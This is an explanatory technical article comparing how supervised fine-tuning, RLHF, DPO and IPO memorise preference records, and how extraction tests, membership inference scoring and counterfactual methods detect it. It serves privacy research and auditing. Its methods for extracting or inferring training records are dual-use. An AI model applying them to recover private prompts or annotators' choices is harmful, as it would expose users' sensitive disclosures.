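# Memorisation of preference data in RLHF and DPO compared with supervised fine-tuning: how to detect and measure it

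## Preference records and what it means to memorise one

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by picking tokens one after another. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then train it further to answer questions in a useful and acceptable way. Much of this further training uses human comparisons, in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. A model memorises a training example when it retains something specific to that example, beyond the patterns it shares with many others. Researchers have measured this extensively in models trained to reproduce text. They have paid less attention to comparisons, where it is less obvious what a model might retain. It could retain the wording of an answer, the fact that one answer beat another, or a change in behaviour from which nobody could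 recover the wording or the preference.

### The four parts of a record

In an invented example, a chatbot user writes, "I've been sober for eight months and my sister gets married in June. Can I have one glass of champagne for the toast?" The chatbot offers two answers. In one, it suggests drinking sparkling juice from a champagne flute and talking to a friend beforehand. In the other, which is more relaxed, it says a single glass probably won't undo eight months of progress. The user clicks on the juice answer, which gives the developer a preference record with four parts. The prompt is the question about the wedding, the chosen answer is the juice answer, the rejected answer is the champagne answer, and the label records that the user chose the juice answer.

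The label often has no column of its own in the training file. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format as a prompt followed by an ordered pair of answers, with the winner first. Swapping the two answers keeps every word of the record but reverses the judgement. This single-bit label is easy to overlook when one thinks of memorisation as reciting text.

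A preference record is cruder than the judgement behind it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic project in which people rated pairs of answers on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The developers reduced each rating to a binary signal before training on it. The chosen answer is also not necessarily correct, because it is only the better of the two and both may be wrong.

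Which part is private depends on where the record came from. In the wedding example, the prompt is the most sensitive part because it discloses a history of trouble with alcohol. Gao and Yang (2026) warn about such records in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. Prompts may disclose health or identity while the feedback discloses beliefs, so protecting only one of the two leaves a gap. Jiang and colleagues start from records where an outsider lacks only the annotator's choice. In a well-known summarisation dataset that OpenAI used, for example, the prompts are public Reddit posts and a model wrote the summaries. A preference between two summaries of a Reddit post is hardly sensitive, but a preference between two answers about abortion or immigration may be. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026)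 deals with an extreme case, in which the labels come from the World Values Survey and cover politics, religion and attitudes to gender. Ranking several answers at once exposes more than comparing a single pair, which is the starting point of *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026).

Ordinary users supply some of this data with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still send such feedback, and the company may then train on the entire conversation around it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out a similar rule: the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may train models on it. That separation by itself leaves a sentence about eight months of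 sobriety where it was. (A thumb judges one answer, so this feedback is not yet a full preference record; it lacks the second answer.)

Human preference data is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with delivery in weekly batches over roughly six weeks, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early material. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert adds that contracts often restrict the buyer from releasing the data. As of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. A competitor who could extract such records from a finished model would get them for less than the original buyer paid. This secrecy also means that outside researchers mostly have to test memorisation on public or synthetic records.

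### Three ways to train on the same record

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the wedding question and the juice answer, but not the champagne answer or the label. The developer feeds in the question followed by the juice answer and adjusts the model to make each token of that answer more probable. In practice, much SFT data consists of answers that people wrote from scratch, without comparing answers. But comparing training methods requires using the same material for all of them, and the chosen answer is the natural one for SFT to copy.

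Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is less direct, and *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three stages. The developer first runs SFT on examples of the task. Next, the developer uses the preference records to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers numerically, so that the juice answer scores above the champagne answer. In the last stage, the language model itself, now called the policy, writes fresh answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model from the first stage. The reinforcement learning stage uses only the prompts and discards any stored answers, so anything the policy learns about juice and champagne in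 that stage comes through the reward model's scores.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the policy on both answers at once, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model, here a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO began. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is similar but uses a different loss function. In both methods, the wording of the two answers and which one was preferred directly affect the policy.

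These routes overlap. RLHF begins with SFT, so if the developer includes the juice answer in that first stage, the finished model may recite it because of SFT rather than reinforcement learning. The same problem arises with DPO, since Jiang and colleagues note that developers often warm the model up with SFT on prompts and answers from the same dataset they will use for DPO. A claim that "the DPO model memorised this record" should therefore come with the model's training history.

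### Extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output training text. In an exact prefix test, a tester gives the model the beginning of a training example and checks whether it continues with the remainder, token for token. For a preference record, the obvious beginning is the prompt, and the remainder is one of the two answers. A broader definition counts training text that comes out under any prompt. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) calls the first kind discoverable memorisation and the second extractable memorisation. Pappu and colleagues choose the prefix test because it is tractable, whereas trying every prompt is impossible.

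Approximate extraction tolerates small differences between the model's output and the training text. Pappu and colleagues count the edits needed to turn the output into the training text, divide by the length of the longer string, and accept a result of up to 0.1. A 300-character answer with twenty characters changed scores about 0.07, so it counts as extracted. This measure excludes a paraphrase in quite different words, although *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes approximate memorisation broadly enough to include similar content.

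The number of attempts also affects whether a test detects memorisation. Many tests use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so yields one output per prompt. In an example from Pythia 12B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024), the correct token ranked second at one position, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and the output then diverged from the training text. Random sampling would sometimes have reproduced the text. A text with a one per cent chance of being generated per attempt has about a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts.

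A match can also overstate memorisation, because a capable model will complete a predictable sentence whether or not it saw that sentence in training. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B. The model reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of passages from its training data. For comparable passages dated after its training cutoff, the calibrated false-positive rate was 1.84 per cent, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With fifty tokens, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. A match on a short answer, which is common in preference data, is therefore weak evidence of memorisation by itself.

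A model can also have memorised a text that researchers fail to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later novel by the same author. After they removed the later novel's quotations of older text, the model assigned passages covering 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than anything in the later novel. Yet it would reproduce only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts.

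### Counterfactual memorisation

The cleanest way to separate memorisation from predictability is to compare models trained with and without the record. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models on each of several text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. A document's counterfactual memorisation is the average share of its tokens that models trained on it predict correctly, minus the average for models not trained on it. If those averages are 80 and 50 per cent, the score is 0.30. A notice printed in capital letters scored 0.65. A templated report on stock options scored 0.04, because models not trained on it could predict it almost as well from its many near-copies.

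Training a large model hundreds of times isn't feasible, so Pappu and colleagues use one fixed control model that trained on none of the records under test. They count a record as memorised when the main model reproduces it and the control does not. This takes less compute but is less precise, because the control lacks all the test records, not just the one being assessed.

A preference record allows two counterfactuals. Researchers can delete the record to measure the effect of the whole record on the model, or keep all its text and reverse the label to isolate the effect of the choice.

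### Membership inference and how to score it

Membership inference requires less than extraction, because the adversary is given a record and only has to decide whether it was in the training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the adversary a training example or a fresh one from the same source. The adversary may query the model and must say which kind of example it received. With preference data, one must also choose what counts as the record. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a test for a prompt with one of its answers from a test for the prompt with both.

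Most tests give each record a score, and a higher score means the record is more likely to be a member. Suppose two tests each score ten members (M) and ten non-members (N), and a researcher ranks each test's scores from highest to lowest.

| Test | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC | Members above every non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M M M N N M N M N M N M N M N M N M N N | 0.65 | 3 of 10 |
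| B | N N M M M M M N M N M N M N M N M N N N | 0.65 | 0 of 10 |

Pairing every member with every non-member gives a hundred pairs. In both tests, the member has the higher score in 65 of them, so the AUROC, which is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, is 0.65. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The tests are equal by that measure, but anyone who had to defend an accusation would prefer test A. With the threshold just above each test's highest-scoring non-member, test A still flags three members, a true-positive rate of 30 per cent with no false positives. Test B flags nobody, and it flags no members even if the researcher tolerates one false positive among the ten non-members. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in a real test, which treated low error on an example as a sign of membership. On an image classifier, the test was right 60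 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time, worse than chance, among the one per cent of images where it was most confident of membership. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent.

Ten non-members are too few to support a figure like that. The calibration used by Cooper and colleagues can establish false-positive rates only in steps of 1/(*N*+1), where *N* is the number of non-members. With ten non-members, the smallest step is about nine per cent, and establishing a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999.

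### One record, three answers

In the wedding example, with invented numbers, a developer trains a model by DPO on the wedding record and many thousands of others. A tester then asks the model the wedding question a thousand times, and it never returns either stored answer, even approximately. The extraction test therefore finds no evidence that the model memorised the record.

A second tester already has the record and compares the probabilities of its two answers. Before DPO, the model gave the juice answer twice the probability of the champagne answer. Afterwards it gave it forty times the probability, a twentyfold shift. The tester makes the same measurement on 99 similar records that the developer left out of training, and none shifts more than sixfold. This is good evidence that the record was in the training data, even though the model has never generated any of its text.

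A third tester has the prompt and the two answers but doesn't know which one the user clicked. The shift correctly points to juice, but this proves little, because most people would have guessed juice from the question alone. If the developer retrains the model with only this label reversed and the champagne answer comes out ahead, the model's behaviour did depend on the user's click.

The answers can differ under another method. An SFT model might reproduce the juice answer word for word without having trained on a comparison. Anyone who knows that the developer copied only chosen answers into the SFT data can still infer the label from that output. If the developer had copied both answers as ordinary text, the model might reproduce either one yet contain no information about which the user preferred.

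## What each training objective does to the probability of its training text

A model can recite a record only if it gives the record's text a high enough probability, and training methods differ in how they change that probability. Each method minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the method's goal. Five losses cover the methods compared here. In the formulas, y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y) is the probability the policy gives an answer y after the prompt. π₀(y) is the same probability under the reference model, here the frozen copy of the policy from before the current training stage. Logarithms are natural and measured in nats, so a fall of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7.

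### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

SFT loss = −log π(y⁺) = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here pₜ is the probability of the answer's t-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens. In the wedding example, SFT would train the model to write the juice answer but not the sentence about eight months of sobriety, unless the developer included prompts in the loss.

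The network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The derivative of −log p with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1. For any other token's logit, it is that token's own probability. Training moves against the derivative, so each step raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and lowers all the others. If the next word of the juice answer has a probability of 0.2, this factor is 0.8; at a probability of 0.99, it is only 0.01. The factor shrinks as p rises but never becomes negative. The loss reaches zero only when every token in the answer has a probability of one, at which point the model would reproduce the answer word for word.

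Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, observed this in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters that they trained on 5,000 examples from public preference datasets. During SFT, the average log-probability of a chosen answer rose from about −130 to −90. The model also became more likely to give the chosen answer from one training question in reply to a different one. SFT can therefore make a text easier to extract even for a tester who doesn't have the right prompt.

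### From the reward model to DPO

Let r(y) be the reward model's score for an answer y. Reward-model training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, so an answer that scores two points higher should win about 88 per cent of the time. The loss is the negative log-probability of the choice that the person made:

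Reward-model loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

Written as a loss, the objective of the reinforcement learning stage is:

RL loss = −average of r(y) + β · KL(π‖π₀)

The average is over answers sampled from the policy π. KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over those same answers. It grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model π₀, which is usually the SFT model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

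As Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, this objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, uses this link between policies and rewards to train the policy directly. Putting the expression for r into the reward-model loss makes Z cancel, because it is the same for both answers:

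DPO loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

The margin m measures how much training has increased the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Halving the probability of both answers leaves m unchanged, so the loss does not determine how likely either answer should be.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and π₀ is frozen, so only the two π terms depend on the policy's weights. Writing ∇ for the derivative with respect to those weights:

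∇(DPO loss) = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

The first term in the brackets acts like SFT on the chosen answer, and the second acts like SFT in reverse on the rejected one. The factor in front shrinks as the margin m grows. With β at 0.1, it falls from 0.05 at the start of training to about 0.012 when m reaches 2, so DPO gives less weight to records whose answers the policy already separates well.

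### A record can fit well and still be harder to recite

Suppose a developer trains a model on the wedding record using DPO with β = 0.1. The log-probability of the juice answer falls by 5 and that of the champagne answer falls by 25. The margin is 0.1 × (−5 + 25) = 2, and the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.13. DPO has fitted the record well, but the juice answer is now about 150 times less likely than before. If the model used to produce it once in 100 attempts, it now does so about once in 15,000.

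The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the juice answer had risen by 10 nats and that of the champagne answer had fallen by 10, which would make the juice answer about 22,000 times more likely than before. A low DPO loss on a record is therefore no evidence that anyone could extract it. The policy has certainly acquired a gap of 20 nats between the two answers, which a tester who has both could measure.

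The model may still be able to produce the text after this fall. A drop of 5 nats over a 60-token answer lowers the probability of each token by about 8 per cent on average, so greedy decoding might still return the juice answer if it did so before.

### How often the chosen answer falls

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the log-probability of chosen answers while the loss improves. In their simplest experiment, they first trained models by SFT on the preferred words, then by DPO on a single prompt with two one-word answers. With "Yes" as the chosen answer and "No" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27 in OLMo-1B and from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts. Some of the lost probability went to near-copies,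 such as "yes" in lower case, which an extraction test would catch only if it allowed inexact matches. When the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected one "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply.

Part of the explanation is how softmax responds when training pushes a token's probability down. If four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, reversing the SFT gradient on the last one raises each of the other logits in proportion to its token's probability. After one step of size one, the probabilities are about 0.89, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002. The most likely token has gained, and the middle two have lost nearly half their probability although training never targeted them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, but once the chosen and rejected answers diverge, the upward and downward pushes apply to different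 contexts, and the network's shared weights carry changes from one to the other. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, both answers became less likely, while the log-probability of whichever tokens the model ranked first at each position of the chosen answer rose from −113 to −63.

The probability of the chosen answers fell more slowly than that of ChatGPT's paraphrases of them. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the training objective directly pushing up the probability of the exact wording. The model may therefore retain a trace of the exact text even as its probability falls.

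Displacement is common but not universal. Razin and colleagues scored pairs by the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers, then trained on subsets of 512 records. The chosen answers lost probability on the most similar pairs and gained it on the least similar. When they selected subsets by edit distance instead, the chosen answers gained probability on average in almost every subset. Pairing good answers with very different bad ones could well make a model more likely to recite the good ones.

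These results are evidence against a stronger claim, reviewed in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answer less likely. The argument for that claim is that log(π(y)/π₀(y)), averaged over the reference model's own outputs, equals −KL(π₀‖π), which is never positive. If the chosen answers are typical of those outputs, as they may be after SFT on the same answers, any change in the policy therefore lowers their average log-probability. The argument does not apply to chosen answers that the reference model would rarely write.

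*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives an idealised analysis that suggests the opposite. It finds that DPO raises an answer's probability when the model underestimates how often that answer beats the alternatives. A chosen answer that appears in only one comparison has always won, so by this rule its probability should rise. But in this analysis, training doesn't change the probability of answers outside the data. In the one-word experiments, words outside the data gained probability while the chosen word lost it, so the analysis leaves out something that matters in real networks.

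More DPO training can further lower the probability of chosen responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs (passes over the data) with about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63 per cent lost more in every later epoch. The figure was 35.57 per cent for a much smaller Qwen model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chatbot answers, so most of the answers that lost probability at first regained some later. The intuition from SFT that each further pass makes a text easier to recite therefore doesn't carry over to DPO.

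Whether DPO appears to raise or lower the probability of the chosen answers also depends on the starting point of the measurement. *ACPO* (2026) tracked each answer's implicit reward, β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), in a model that answers questions about images. Under standard DPO, the chosen answers' reward rose briefly, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected answers reached −25. The chosen answers still ended up more likely than they were before DPO, because their reward was positive, but *ACPO* treats the decline from the peak as displacement.

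A fall in probability is not by itself a sign that the model trained on a record. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found that chosen and rejected answers lost probability there too.

Developers often add an SFT term to the DPO loss to stop the probability of chosen answers from falling. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, did this with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and 549 training pairs about company filings. The probability of chosen answers stayed roughly level, and over 96 per cent of the margin came from lowering the probability of rejected answers. The pairs were synthetic and easy to tell apart, and Yuan did not run a comparison without the SFT term. Because the SFT term directly trains the model towards every chosen token, a finding that DPO doesn't make text easier to extract may not apply to this version.

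### IPO aims at a finite gap

IPO keeps the comparison between the two answers but changes the target. Let h be the gap before scaling, so that m = βh. Then:

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Papers often write τ instead of β here. With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5 nats. The table applies the losses to the wedding record and lists all changes since the start of training in nats.

| Juice answer | Champagne answer | Gap h | Change in SFT loss | DPO loss | IPO loss |
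|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 25 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | −10 | 0.13 | 225 |
| −5 | −25 | 20 | +5 | 0.13 | 225 |
| −5 | −10 | 5 | +5 | 0.47 | 0 |

DPO's loss reaches zero only when the gap is infinite, so DPO would keep widening a gap of 20, though more and more slowly. IPO would lower the probability of the juice answer relative to the champagne answer until the gap was back at 5.

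The difference matters because most preference datasets hold only one judgement per pair. Suppose three quarters of people would choose the juice answer. With many judgements in that proportion, the best gap under DPO would be about 11 nats, where σ(βh) = 0.75. With only one judgement, the preference looks unanimous and the best gap is infinite, even if the user made that judgement by mistake. Changing β alters how fast the gap grows in nats but does not give it a limit. Under IPO, the best gap is 5 for a single judgement and would be 2.5 for many judgements split three to one.

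Yuan describes unbounded growth of the margin as the problem that IPO was designed to prevent. In Yuan's own runs, which averaged log-probabilities over tokens and set β to 0.5, the DPO margin reached about 7. That corresponds to 14 nats per token, almost all of it from the rejected answers, whose tokens became on average about a million times less likely. (The same models showed a margin of only about 3 when Yuan measured them at higher numerical precision, so this figure depends partly on the measurement.)

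If training goes on for long enough, DPO should therefore leave some training records with far larger gaps than any unseen record, while IPO should leave its training records clustered around the target. This clustering limits how far one record can stand out, but the training records can still be detectable as a group. If unseen records had gaps scattered between −3 and 4 and every training record had a gap near 5, a membership test would separate them easily. IPO's target also doesn't constrain the absolute probability of either answer. The last row of the table fits the target perfectly even though the juice answer is about 150 times less likely, and Razin and colleagues found displacement in their IPO runs too.

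### Why RLHF is a narrower channel

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the policy's gradient is roughly the average of A(y) · ∇log π(y). As Lambert describes, y is an answer sampled from the current policy. Its advantage, A(y), measures how much better it scored than expected. Unlike the DPO gradient, this gradient contains neither y⁺ nor y⁻, so recorded answers affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

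Ten epochs of SFT therefore raise the probability of the same words ten times, whereas reinforcement learning reuses the prompts but trains on new answers that the policy writes in each epoch. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts SFT and DPO with GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same way.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a rough estimate of how much information each method supplies. In supervised learning, the amount is proportional to the number of tokens, whereas in this kind of reinforcement learning it is roughly constant per sampled answer, regardless of the answer's length. In one of the post's experiments, a model attempted about 10,000 maths problems 32 times each, which at one bit per attempt provided about 320,000 bits. The post also reports that training a small add-on with about three million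 parameters worked as well for reinforcement learning as training the full model, while small add-ons ran out of capacity in SFT.

An answer with a log-probability of −130, the SFT starting point in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, takes about 190 bits to specify. At one bit per sample, conveying its exact wording would take at least 190 samples, even if the scores conveyed nothing else, and in practice they mostly reflect general quality. The label on a preference record is only one bit, so the limited information in each score is a much stronger argument against the policy memorising the wording than against it learning which answer won.

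One bit per sample is only an approximation for RLHF. The maths answers were either right or wrong, while a reward model's score can take many values. Xiao and colleagues also note that RLHF uses a value model to spread credit over individual tokens. Moreover, limiting the amount of information doesn't determine what it is about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning achieves a lot with few bits because they are precisely targeted and the model is already close to the desired behaviour. By the same reasoning, the policy might learn a recorded answer from very few bits if it was already close to writing it.

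### Where the narrow channel widens

That situation is realistic because developers often collect preferences on pairs of answers that their own SFT model wrote. If the policy has a one per cent chance per sample of writing a recorded answer, it has about a 27 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 32 samples. Each time it does, a reward model that has learned to favour that exact text gives it a high score, and the update makes that text more likely. The policy could easily produce a short recorded answer by chance, but would practically never produce one with a log-probability of −130.

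When the KL penalty is weak, even a modest reward bonus for a remembered answer could in principle make that answer dominate. In the exact solution above, each one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by e^(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Overcoming a 130-nat disadvantage would take a lead of 13 points at β = 0.1 but only 1.3 points at β = 0.01. Pappu and colleagues measured the penalty's effect in code completion. Feng and colleagues argue that DPO exposes membership more than PPO, but their derivation omits the penalty by setting β to zero.

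The exact solution describes where training would end if it could find every answer, but actual training learns only from the answers the policy samples. Many epochs help only if the reward rises as those answers get closer to the recorded text. For example, a reward model might give higher rewards for phrases from the juice answer, such as the sparkling juice in a champagne flute. The policy could then pick up one phrase after another and move towards the recorded wording before ever producing it in full. If the reward model favours only the complete text, near matches get no extra reward, and further epochs add samples without moving the policy towards that text.

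None of these conditions is necessary if the SFT stage already included the chosen answers. A strong KL penalty, which otherwise guards against memorisation, then helps preserve whatever the model memorised during that stage.

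## What is known about memorisation in supervised fine-tuning

SFT is the baseline for any claim about preference training. Models memorise their SFT data, but how much they memorise depends so heavily on the training set-up that no single figure can represent it.

Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, identified a phase of fine-tuning in which a model memorises more of its data while its predictions on unseen text get neither better nor worse. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found that the amount of memorisation varies with the task. According to *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), much memorisation happens in the early epochs, before performance on held-out data peaks, so stopping training at that peak doesn't prevent it.

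### How often the model sees a text

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2, an open code model, on 20,000 Java files for three epochs. They gave each model 100 tokens from a training file and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 exactly. Java is repetitive, so they ran the same test before fine-tuning to see how many samples the models could already complete. The table gives the percentage of samples reproduced after fine-tuning, with the percentage-point increase over the earlier test in brackets.

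| Copies in the fine-tuning data | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 (+2.5) | 6.1 (+4.2) | 7.5 (+5.2) |
| 2 | 23.7 (+17.2) | 23.8 (+18.1) | 35.2 (+27.7) |
| 3 | 45.1 (+32.9) | 45.0 (+34.8) | 54.4 (+41.7) |
| More than 3 | 63.1 (+36.8) | 57.8 (+32.9) | 60.9 (+30.9) |

Samples with two copies were four to five times as likely to be reproduced as samples with one. A preference record that appears once in its dataset corresponds to the first row, where fine-tuning added at most about five percentage points.

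However, the rows contain different samples, and the kind of code that developers copy may be easier to memorise. Among samples with three copies, the largest model reproduced 69 per cent of licence notices but only 39 per cent of ordinary program code. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) avoided this problem by varying the number of copies of the same 50 secrets. These were canaries, records planted in the training data to measure memorisation, and each contained an email address or phone number. Because the secrets stayed the same, repetition was clearly the cause when the share that Gemma-2-2B reproduced, given the text before each secret, rose from zero after training on one copy to 36 per cent after five and 90 per cent after ten.

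The number of copies needed for memorisation varies even between models of similar size. In a larger experiment by Noor and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64 per cent of the secrets at ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none at ten and 62 per cent at fifty. The fine-tuning data also included a task of picking personal details out of text, which may have made these models more likely than an ordinary chatbot to produce such details.

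More epochs have a similar effect to more copies. For samples with more than three copies, the smallest StarCoder2 model's rate rose from 26 per cent before fine-tuning to 46, 60 and 63 per cent after successive epochs. Extending the prompt from 100 to 250 tokens also raised the largest model's rate after fine-tuning from 61 to 89 per cent, although its rate before fine-tuning rose too, from 30 to about 41 per cent. A tester with only a short chat question may therefore extract less than these figures suggest.

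After a few exposures, a model can memorise part of an example but too little for extraction. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted random eight-digit numbers as answers in SFT data for a small Qwen model. Each number takes 26.4 bits to specify. After three epochs, the model had stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. Storing 4.5 bits raises the chance of producing the right number from about one in 90 million to one in four million. That is still too low for extraction by sampling, but a tester who already had the number could measure the difference.

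### Text that appears only in the prompt

The most sensitive part of the wedding record is the prompt, which SFT usually leaves out of the loss. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied a comparable case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They used 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries to train models to write a patient's follow-up plan, so personal names appeared in the input but not in the text the models learned to write.

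A strict extraction test found almost no effect of fine-tuning. Given the 50 tokens before each name, Llama 3.2 1B completed one name correctly before fine-tuning and one afterwards. When the prompt also included the first character of the name, correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 distinct names both times. The number of correct completions also varied widely across repeated training runs, with an average of 46 and a standard deviation of 26.

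In this experiment, how often a name occurred explained only 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it. This is compatible with the strong effect of repetition on planted secrets, because the loss directly trained the model to write those secrets as answers. The count in the hospital study was also lenient because it included any name from the dataset, whichever prompt had produced it, so a common name could be counted by chance.

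### Learning rate, dataset size and model size

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. In the hospital data, names in document headers were among the most frequent, but Szep and colleagues found that the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Comparisons between training methods can easily be misleading because each method has its own usual learning rate. Tan and colleagues, for example, ran SFT at ten times the rate they used for reinforcement learning.

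Learning rate is also hard to separate from dataset size. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the best learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems fell from 0.0002 with 5,000 examples to 0.00002 with 100,000. Keeping the rate fixed as the dataset grows may therefore leave the model badly tuned, but retuning it means that learning rate and dataset size change together.

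Once a model has no room left, more data should reduce how much it memorises of each example. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that total memorisation then stays constant, so doubling the dataset halves the average amount memorised per example. Fine-tuning may never reach that limit. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical small add-on for a seven-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits. That could store the exact wording of roughly 400,000 answers the size of the example in the previous section (190 bits). The estimate comes from training designed to store as much as possible, so ordinary SFT may store less.

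Larger models generally memorise more. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of several GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text for five epochs. A loss-based membership test had an AUROC of 0.60 on the smallest model and 0.99 on the largest (1.5 billion parameters). Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable, but their results support this only for samples with more than three copies. For samples with one to three copies, the largest model gained most.

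Both studies used one learning rate for all model sizes. *Unveiling Over-Memorization* found that larger models work best at lower rates, so a shared rate may have been relatively high for the larger models and exaggerated the effect of size.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Many developers instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) report in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* that LoRA makes training data much harder to detect. They trained models both ways on 10,000 passages of news text and measured how many passages a membership inference test identified as training data at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

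| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

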